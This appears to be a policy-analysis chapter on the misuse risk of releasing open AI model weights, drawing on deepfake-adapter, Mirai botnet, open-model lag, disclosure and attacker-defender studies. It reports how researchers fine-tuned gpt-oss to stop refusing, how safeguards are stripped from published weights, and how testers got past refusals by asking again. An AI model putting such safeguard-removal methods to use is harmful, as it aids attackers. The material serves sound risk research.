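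### When a model is too large for most people to run

A model's size affects who gains from its release, because weights can be available to people who lack the hardware to run them. According to figures from Solaiman and colleagues, hosted access to Llama 3.1 405B cost $16 per million output tokens in early 2025. The $200,000 needed for processors to run it at home would have bought 12.5 billion tokens. A novice who wants a few hundred pages of text is better off with the hosted version.

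A funded group may still prefer the weights, because then no provider can monitor its use or cut off its access. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy and control among the benefits of running a model locally, and a criminal group benefits from both as much as a hospital does.

Suppose that 300 amateurs could misuse a hosted model but can't run its weights, and that five funded groups could use the weights but would quickly lose access to the hosted version. A developer that replaces hosted access with open weights reduces M from 300 to 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the five groups intend to do. M may not stay at 5, because another company can download the weights and offer the model through a cheap website with no monitoring. The amateurs could then misuse it again, which would raise M to 305.

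That last step turns a file that few people can use into a service that almost anyone can use. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have used apps built on image generators to make intimate images of others without their consent, and that some of the users and victims were minors.

### Deepfake models ready to download

Deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people, show how popular a small convenience can be. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% were adapters made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Of the 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers identified by hand on two websites, 96% depicted women.

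Making such an adapter apparently takes little work. Hawkins and colleagues found many model descriptions that mention as few as 20 images of the person, and a tutorial advertising results in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They did not test these figures, and the 15 minutes probably exclude the time a beginner needs to learn the software.

Even so, far more people seem to have wanted a finished adapter than were willing to make and share one. Only 2,804 users uploaded the models, which averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of the uploaders shared only one model each, while one person shared 975. Tips were not their motive, since all the models together earned roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

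The download count is not an estimate of M. One person can download dozens of models, and some people may never use the ones they download. Hawkins and colleagues couldn't count the images people made or tell how many downloaders would otherwise have trained an adapter themselves. The figures suggest that many people, like the 9,000 in the invented population, will do a little work but not much more. An adapter that saves them an hour might matter more to them than a technical breakthrough that saves a laboratory a year.

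An attacker who uploads something useful also lowers other people's friction. If each new entrant does this, a release can bring in more people than the first calculation of M would predict, because the first entrants make it worthwhile for others to follow. This kind of interaction doesn't violate monotonicity.

### Attackers who compete

Competition between attackers can break monotonicity. Suppose a fixed number of hackable devices is worth 100 person-weeks in total to five criminal gangs. The gangs share the devices equally, so each gets 20 person-weeks of value, and each must put in 8 person-weeks of work to keep operating. Then someone publishes a scanning tool that only the most skilled gang can use. That gang takes four-fifths of the devices, and the other four give up because their shares are now worth only 5 person-weeks each, less than the work they must put in. M falls from 5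 to 1, even though friction has not risen for anyone.

Total misuse doesn't have to fall with the number of gangs, because the remaining gang can take over the abandoned devices. Suppose instead that the published tool works for everyone and halves the cost of an operation to 4. Up to 24 gangs could then profit from equal shares. M might rise almost fivefold while the number of hacked devices stays the same.

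Such competition followed the publication of Mirai's source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked machines whose operator can order them to flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried to log in to them with 62 common usernames and passwords.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several operators were using Mirai. But they could not link each group to a separate operator, and some groups attacked the same victims, so one person may have run more than one group.

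Some entrants succeeded without improving the published code. On 21 October, one group attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues saw no sign that this group had developed its malware over time, yet its botnet became the largest of all by a rough measure of size. Another group kept adding new passwords but ranked only 19th of 33. The original botnet, which had dominated in late September, lost ground to newer ones within weeks.

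The operators fought over the same devices. Once Mirai infected a machine, it shut down competing malware on it, including other versions of Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped the control servers they saw issuing attacks into 93 clusters and found that Mirai botnets had attacked 26 of the clusters.

The number of infected devices did not reliably rise with the number of operators. Before the release, Mirai controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices. The number peaked at 600,000 in late November, just after some versions had begun to exploit a newly discovered flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Antonakakis and colleagues think that patches for those routers probably explain much of the fall, and that some network operators may have acted against the older infections. The number of infected devices seems to have depended more on which weaknesses could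 be exploited than on how many groups were competing for devices.

The study can't show whether the release led to more attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks, but the log begins on 27 September, three days before the code came out, too short a period for a comparison. Mirai had already produced a flood of 623 gigabits per second, among the largest known at the time, on 21 September. Nobody knows how many more attacks its creators would have launched if they had kept the code private.

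Botnet operators also had to keep working after they started. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to observe 300 million infection attempts by Mirai and related botnets. These botnets would have died out if their operators had not kept restarting the spread. An operator's friction includes this upkeep, so someone who found the code easy to launch might still quit after a month. The study also found that malware authors adopted their competitors' methods over time, so even rivals can make one another's work easier.

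Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* reports that inexperienced hackers made small changes to Mirai's code, built botnets and sometimes rented them out. A customer who rents one needs money but no technical skill, so counting only the people able to run Mirai would miss some of the misuse that its release made possible.

### Switching from one tool to another

Some people who misuse a new tool could already misuse an older one, so they were part of M before the new tool came out. If 1,000 people misuse a newly released model and 900 of them moved from an earlier one, M has risen by only 100.

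This makes the deepfake figures harder to interpret. The number of celebrity models uploaded each month jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image generator, and reached almost 2,400 in December. That month, 44.3% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were deepfake models. Since the overall number of uploads grew, Flux did more than replace older generators such as Stable Diffusion. But people who had already made an adapter of a celebrity for Stable Diffusion may have made a second one for Flux, which would raise the number of uploads without adding attackers. Hawkins and colleagues did not report how many of the uploaders were new.

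Switching can change what attackers can do even if it leaves M unchanged. They presumably switch because the new tool is cheaper or better, and better tools may produce more convincing images or larger attacks.

Attackers also switch tools when authorities shut one down, which limits how much removing a tool reduces M. In August 2025, US authorities charged the alleged operator of a botnet called Rapper Bot and seized its control servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that competing botnets quickly took over Rapper Bot's devices, including Aisuru, which is based on the leaked Mirai code. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, said that even if owners clean such devices, other malware generally reinfects them within minutes after they reconnect.

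In October 2025, Aisuru's operators sent a brief test flood of 29.6 terabits per second, more than 45 times the traffic of the 2016 attack. KrebsOnSecurity estimates that Aisuru has about 300,000 devices, no more than Mirai had at times before its code was released, so the capacity for harm grew far more than the number of hijacked devices.

A larger operation followed in March 2026, when an international task force took down Aisuru and three other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* (Apostol, 2026). Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control addresses remained active afterwards, but that its reported infrastructure had more than doubled since before the takedown. The operators may have been replacing what they lost, but the number of reported addresses can also rise because more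 people are looking for them.

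## Comparable models from elsewhere, and whom withholding delays

Botnet operators who lose one tool can move to another, and people who want to misuse an AI model may have the same choice. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish its weights (W), but a rival has already published weights that work equally well for the hazardous task. In the invented cost table, the attacker who starts from nothing no longer has to spend 80 person-weeks building a base model. Releasing W therefore saves this attacker nothing:

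| Other public artifacts | Person-weeks before and after releasing W, with no substitute | Person-weeks before and after releasing W, with equivalent weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, then 20 | 20, then 20 |
| C | 96, then 16 | 16, then 16 |
| D | 85, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| D and C | 81, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

The rival's release puts every attacker in the position of the company that had its own base model, whereas a stolen copy of a closed model puts only the thieves and the people they share it with in that position.

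But the substitute has to be good at the particular task. If the rival's weights needed 6 extra person-weeks of training to match W on that task, an attacker who also had the data would need 11 person-weeks with the rival's weights and 5 with W. Releasing W would then bring the project within a budget of 10 person-weeks, even if the two models scored similarly on general tests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

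A new closed model often has no public equivalent at release, so a developer that withholds weights relies partly on the time open models take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

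Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The 93-day figure therefore measures how long ago a closed model reached that level, and doesn't predict when an open model will match today's best closed model. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

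Other estimates of the general lag are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed the leading closed models in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warned that two closed models had made unusually large advances in April, which open models might not repeat. In October, Barry compared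 the newer GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on different tests and found a gap of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which suggests that the gap had not continued to close.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one way to catch up. Developers use hosted access to keep control of a capability, but others can use that access to train substitutes. Distillation may not copy every skill equally well, though. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, it did much worse than the leading US models at attacking software, and The Decoder offered distillation as a possible explanation. A hosted model that refuses to write exploits would give an imitator few examples to learn from.

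Training a model on good examples may not improve it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on successful solutions to hacking puzzles. The solutions came from a forerunner of the company's closed model o3, but gpt-oss did not improve. It had already had extensive training, so a less developed model might have gained more.

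Some people also can't run the substitutes they download. Daniel Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accordingly expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models. Others may not have to wait long, though. A 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

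### Who has to wait

A state agency might steal a closed model's weights within weeks, while a hospital's security team has to wait for a model it can legally download. Commey builds this difference into a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, including the many people who maintain widely used software.

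A developer that already has a powerful model can choose one of four policies:

- Under controlled access, the weights stay private.
- Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model some time before the public does.
- Under safeguarded release, the developer publishes the weights at once with default protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.
- Under minimally restricted release, it publishes them at once without most of these protections.

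Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ. The probability that a group has found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, so defenders wait 1.43 years on average and sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05.

An immediate release raises this probability to 1 for both groups. If the model gives a group q units of useful capability, the release adds an average of

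q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q e^(−λt)

at time t. This amount shrinks as the group becomes more likely to have a substitute anyway. The cost table shows the extreme case, in which the attacker already has one and gains nothing.

With equal usefulness, a release adds more to whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. People who favour open release often assume that this is the defenders, but Commey gives a case in which it is the adversaries:

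| Case | Adversaries' rate and usefulness | Defenders' rate and usefulness | Added to adversaries after one year | Added to defenders after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95; 1.10 | 0.70; 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Adversaries find substitutes slowly | 0.2; 1 | 1.5; 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| The model is much more useful to adversaries | 2; 5 | 0.5; 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the second case, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In the third, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from the release, because the model is five times as useful to them.

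The answer also depends on the date. With the baseline values, release helps adversaries more than defenders for about the first seven months, because the model is slightly more useful to adversaries. After that, it helps defenders more. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of getting a substitute under controlled access, and if so, they gain the full q from release at any date.

Public substitutes narrow the difference between how long adversaries and defenders wait. Suppose comparable open models appear at a rate of 2 a year and both groups can use them. The rates of separate channels add, so the baseline rates become 2.95 and 2.70 a year, and the average waits fall to about 4.1 and 4.4 months. Withholding then delays both groups only briefly and by nearly the same amount. Defenders wait much longer than adversaries only if adversaries have routes that defenders lack, such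 as theft.

### When release does better than control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm controlled access prevents. Commey first examines this with a simplified version of the model in which harm is proportional to capability. Let Ψ be the welfare of a broad release minus the welfare of controlled access, so that release is better when Ψ is positive. Then

Ψ(λ) = Ψ(0) + K × λ / (λ + ρ),

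where λ is the adversaries' rate and ρ is the yearly discount rate, which gives later harms less weight. K is the total discounted harm that adversaries would do with the model if they had it from the start. The fraction λ / (λ + ρ) is the share of K that they manage to do despite controlled access. It rises from 0, if they never find a substitute, towards 1, if they find one at once.

Ψ(0) is usually negative if controlled access prevents a lot of harm. Let θ be the size of this initial disadvantage divided by K, or −Ψ(0)/K. If θ lies between 0 and 1, there is exactly one rate at which the two policies are equally good:

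λ\* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Broad release is better than control above this rate and worse below it. With Commey's baseline discount rate of 0.35 and a θ of 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if adversaries wait less than about 11 months on average. If θ is 0.9, they would have to wait less than about 4 months.

A threshold doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse would be severe enough to push θ above 1, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits of release are so large that θ is negative, release is better even if they never find any.

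A defender-first window is a compromise, but it gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying the model before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a three-month window works 42% of the time. A window of 1.72 years works 72% of the time, which is close to the maximum for any window because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year window works 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. The formula doesn't account for leaks from the defenders who get early access.

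### How welfare changes with openness

Commey's full comparison of the four policies lets harm rise faster than in proportion to the adversaries' advantage over defenders. It also chooses the window length that gives the highest welfare, up to a limit of two years. Welfare is the discounted value of the benefits minus ongoing harm and one-time costs. These costs include an allowance for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The baseline values give the following results, with the policies in order of openness:

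| Policy | Benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries, given the defence | Harm from opportunistic attackers | One-time and delay costs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded weights | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

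As openness increases, welfare rises and then falls, even though Commey assumes that opportunistic misuse rises with openness, as the fourth column shows. More openness also gives more defenders a useful model, which reduces the harm from sophisticated adversaries. The two kinds of harm add up to 1.69, 1.44, 1.70 and 2.58, so total harm falls and then rises. Safeguarded release does better than controlled access because it brings more benefits with almost the same harm.

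This result doesn't contradict monotone friction, because it concerns harm and welfare, and the four policies are not nested.

Commey also chose the baseline values to illustrate how the mechanisms interact and did not estimate them from data. The best window of 1.72 years is close to the two-year limit, so it isn't a recommendation.

To see how much the ranking depends on these choices, Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. These shares describe the combinations Commey tried, not the probability that a policy is right.

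The level of opportunistic misuse affected the results more than the speed of adversaries' substitution. Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. For substitution, it won 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% in the fastest. A committee that knew exactly how fast spies could steal a model would therefore still need to know how many less capable people a release would enable.

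The treatment of those people is a weak point. The baseline assumes that controlled access limits opportunistic misuse to 4% of its full level forever, although the same people could use a rival's open model. Suppose that, under either controlled access or safeguarded weights, they could turn to a rival's minimally restricted model after two years on average. With everything else unchanged, welfare would fall to about −2.46 under controlled access and about −1.76 under safeguarded weights. It would stay at −1.955 under minimally restricted weights, which would now do better than controlled access.

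Commey also holds the release of training data and code fixed, so the model can't show whether publishing a dataset alongside the weights would change the ranking. In the invented cost table it easily could, because the attacker with 10 person-weeks can't use W until D is public. Releasing the data would raise that attacker's q from zero to a large value.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from published weights, so the safeguards do not hinder them. But in the baseline, the safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse, because some people lack the skill or patience to remove them. They also hinder honest work and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. Compared with minimally restricted release, the safeguards raise the harm from sophisticated adversaries from 0.81 to 1.03 but cut the harm from opportunistic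 attackers from 1.77 to 0.67.

The safeguards would be worth having even if they worked much less well. With the other baseline values unchanged, safeguarded release does better than minimally restricted release if the safeguards deter more than about 14% of opportunistic misuse, and better than controlled access if they deter more than about 42%.

Deterrence is likely to weaken after release. Removing the safeguards takes some skill, but once one person has done it, others can download the altered copy, as Tse and colleagues point out. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An opportunistic attacker then only needs to find the right file. If deterrence fell from 62% to 40% as a result, safeguarded release would do slightly worse than controlled access in Commey's baseline.

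Some recent open models were released with little protection against hacking requests. GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's testers got occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, but overcame them by asking again. A release with safeguards like these is closer to Commey's minimally restricted policy, at least for hacking.

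### Testing gpt-oss against its rivals

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models when deciding whether to release it in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for dangerous biological, chemical or hacking ability, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices substantial help in creating a known threat.

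Wallace and colleagues answered them by acting as the attacker. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

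The biology version was generally the most capable open model tested, but not by much. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on one test of practical knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and clearly better than the other open models on a third test. In evaluations with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing and about the same as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

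OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already public, and it published the model. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with. As they acknowledge, this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models, so it probably makes gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was.

Using o3 as a baseline is less cautious because it was available only as a hosted model. Someone who avoids hosted models for fear of getting caught may gain a lot from an open-weight model that is no more capable than o3.

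The baseline can also change while a developer is testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, another open model in the comparison, came out too late for the SecureBio evaluations. If their developers had waited until after August to release them, gpt-oss would have had fewer comparable models and a larger marginal risk, even with the same weights. Zhang cautions that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

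### Many small steps

Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed on judging openness by marginal risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any one release causing a clear jump. They recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

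Suppose every developer follows a rule that its release may lower friction by no more than 10% from the current level. If friction starts at 100 person-weeks and each release lowers it by the full 10%, the first brings it to 90 and the second to 81. After 22 releases it is below 10, and the attacker with 10 person-weeks can go ahead even though every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit, such as a ban on any release that brings friction below 30, would have stopped the twelfth release.

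General test scores show a similar rise. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open model Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 from December scores 146.5, and Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 scores 148.2. Two models from April, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, score 149.9 and 151.6 respectively. Each gain is at most 1.8 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score, but the total is 5.8 points in nine months, about 70% of the difference between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores measure general ability, so they don't show how much more dangerous the models became.

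Marginal risk can also mislead two developers who are about to publish equivalent weights and know each other's plans. Each can correctly argue that its own release adds nothing, because the other's weights will be public anyway. But together the two releases save 80 person-weeks for the attacker who starts from nothing. The two sets of weights are redundant artifacts, so withholding works only if both developers do it.

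### Why published weights become easier to misuse

A developer's tests before release measure how difficult misuse is on one date. The released files then stay the same, but other people keep publishing better training methods, software and data. Each addition can make the files easier to misuse, although higher processor prices or stricter customer checks at cloud companies could offset this.

The GLM models show how much developers can improve a model without building a new base. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August that it had built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the training that follows the first, general phase. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 two months earlier already had a model built on that base but lacked the new training. Z.ai could afford this training more easily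 than most attackers could, but the methods may become cheaper and more widely known.

Wallace and colleagues list several improvements they left out of their attack on gpt-oss. An attacker could divide a task among several copies of the model, connect the model to specialised hacking software, or train it further on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed. Any of these might have raised the scores, and anyone who has kept the model's files can still try them.

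In the cost table, an attacker who has W but neither D nor C faces 20 person-weeks of work. If better tools cut this by 30% a year, it falls to 14 person-weeks after one year and 9.8 after two. If a committee approved releasing W because an attacker with 10 person-weeks could not finish the work, that reason would hold for almost two years.

A comparison with rival models wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same tools usually work on their weights too. If equivalent weights were already public, the marginal risk of W for this attacker would be zero at release and still zero two years later, even though the project had gone from infeasible to feasible. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the capability levels that trigger extra precautions lower for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer can't add controls once the weights are out. Falling friction is another reason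 to set them lower.

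## Defenders who use the same release

The tools and training methods that make published weights easier to misuse are also available to defenders. Harm can therefore fall even as opportunities for misuse increase, as in the earlier example of a published software flaw. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and half succeed, causing 50 incidents. After a release, they make 150 attempts, but defenders have improved enough that only 20% succeed, causing 30 incidents.

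If each attacker makes one attempt, harm is

H = M × s × d,

where M is misuse opportunity, s is the share of attempts that succeed and d is the average damage from a success. When M rises by half, harm falls only if s × d falls by more than a third. If one attempt in three had succeeded after the release, there would still have been 50 incidents. And if each of the 30 incidents did twice as much damage as before, total harm would have risen by a fifth.

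A lower success rate doesn't prove that defenders have improved. Suppose the original 100 attackers still succeed half the time, and 50 less skilled newcomers succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate drops from 50% to 40%, but incidents rise from 50 to 60. Harm can fall only if the original attackers succeed less often, do less damage or give up.

A release helps defenders only if they learn something new from it, turn that into a working defence, and get the defence to the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the first step often fails. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders gain little from a warning about it. They gain much more if a system has many hidden weaknesses, as software usually does, and someone tells them about a particular one.

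### How long to keep a software flaw secret

Someone who discovers a flaw in a program faces a small version of the release decision. Publishing the flaw at once helps attackers, but keeping it secret gives the program's vendor little reason to fix it quickly. In *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a coordinator who chooses how long to wait before publishing and a vendor who chooses when to release a patch. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the best policy in that model is a deadline long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make it act.

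Publishing a flaw immediately and giving the vendor no deadline can both lead to more damage than a well-chosen deadline. In an invented example, some attackers already know about a flaw and do 1 unit of damage a week. Publishing it before a patch is ready raises this to 10 units a week, and the patch ends the damage. The vendor can finish the patch in 6 weeks if it hurries, but it uses any extra time it is given, up to 20 weeks if there is no deadline. The total damage is then 60 units with immediate publication, 33 with a 3-week deadline, 6 with a 6-week deadline, 12 with a 12-week deadline, and 20 with no deadline.

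Ninety days became the industry norm for disclosing flaws. Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, and will cut this deadline to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. The vendor in the example would miss a 30-day deadline unless it learned to write patches faster.

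Keeping a flaw secret for a time protects people only if attackers don't find it in the meantime. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers work out from it what the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI weakens both protections, because many people can now search for the same flaw with little effort, and attackers can turn a patch into an attack in hours rather than days or weeks.

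*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws disclosed in full to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. The data were alerts from intrusion detection systems at a security company's clients in 2006 and 2007. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

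Full disclosure thus seems to have given attackers more opportunity without producing more attacks, but it may still have increased harm. Early attacks hit more unpatched machines, and the same number of attacks may do more damage if they reach more organisations. The effect of disclosure was also larger in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy defenders. This matters more now that AI models can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks.

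### When both sides search harder

A public model that finds flaws increases what attackers and defenders can each do with a given amount of effort. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked which side benefits when both invest more. Their model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and patches D. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the expected number of zero-days is

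A × (N − D)/N.

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's prospects first improve and then get worse:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected number that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because invaders can go through the gap.

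The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same model, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If they always found the same ones, the attacker would never get a zero-day, however many flaws the model found. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might well produce more overlap than human searchers do, so they considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

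They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose that before a release, each side finds 2 flaws out of 10 and the defender patches both. The attacker gets 1.6 zero-days on average. The new model lets each side find 8, but the defender has time to patch only 4. The attacker now gets 8 × 6/10 = 4.8 zero-days on average, three times as many as before. The defender would have to patch all 8 to bring the number back to 1.6, and more than 8 to be better off than before the release.

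### A game between a developer, defenders and attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out time, which matters because a patch that arrives after the attack is of limited use. Landolt and colleagues modelled the race between attackers and defenders and asked how long a head start a developer should give defenders with a new AI model.

The developer moves first. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it only to defenders for some number of weeks before releasing it to everyone, or withhold it from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game. A side that doesn't have the new model uses the previous one.

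Defenders and attackers then work on the same one to three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use the exploit every week. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Testing delays the patch, but an untested patch might break customers' software. Users then install the patch gradually over about nine weeks, and damage shrinks as they do. Once the patch ships, attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

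A computer can solve this game by working backwards. It starts with the final week, when the players have no later weeks to consider, and calculates the best play for both sides in every possible situation. It uses those results to solve the week before, and so on back to the first week. This gives the value of the game for one release policy. Landolt and colleagues repeat the calculation for every policy and choose the one with the highest defender welfare minus the cost of delay. Defender welfare is the negative of the sum of the damage from attacks and the cost of the defenders' work.

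Nobody has measured the weekly chance of completing each step with a given model. Landolt and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1, a language model, play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona estimated the probabilities using test results for attack and defence tasks and the documentation for the models under study. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, the average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, they were 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%.

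A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with one week for shipping and without the attackers' second route, gives these times:

| Who has which model | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
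| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attackers' advantage to the extra steps defenders must take. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows defenders with GPT-4o, a much older model, finishing first despite those steps. Attackers overtook defenders because later models improved more at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. Better models also don't shorten the nine weeks users take to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready sooner can do more damage before the patch reaches everyone.

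In the full game, defenders gain far more from a lead over attackers than from a better model that both sides share. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. Defender welfare barely changes, rising from −13.79 to −13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers stay at the level of Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

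### The 24-week window

If there are two flaws to work on, the best release policy for Mythos Preview in this game is to give it to defenders 24 weeks before everyone else. Compared with immediate public release, this raises welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The developer loses 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total. If there is only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

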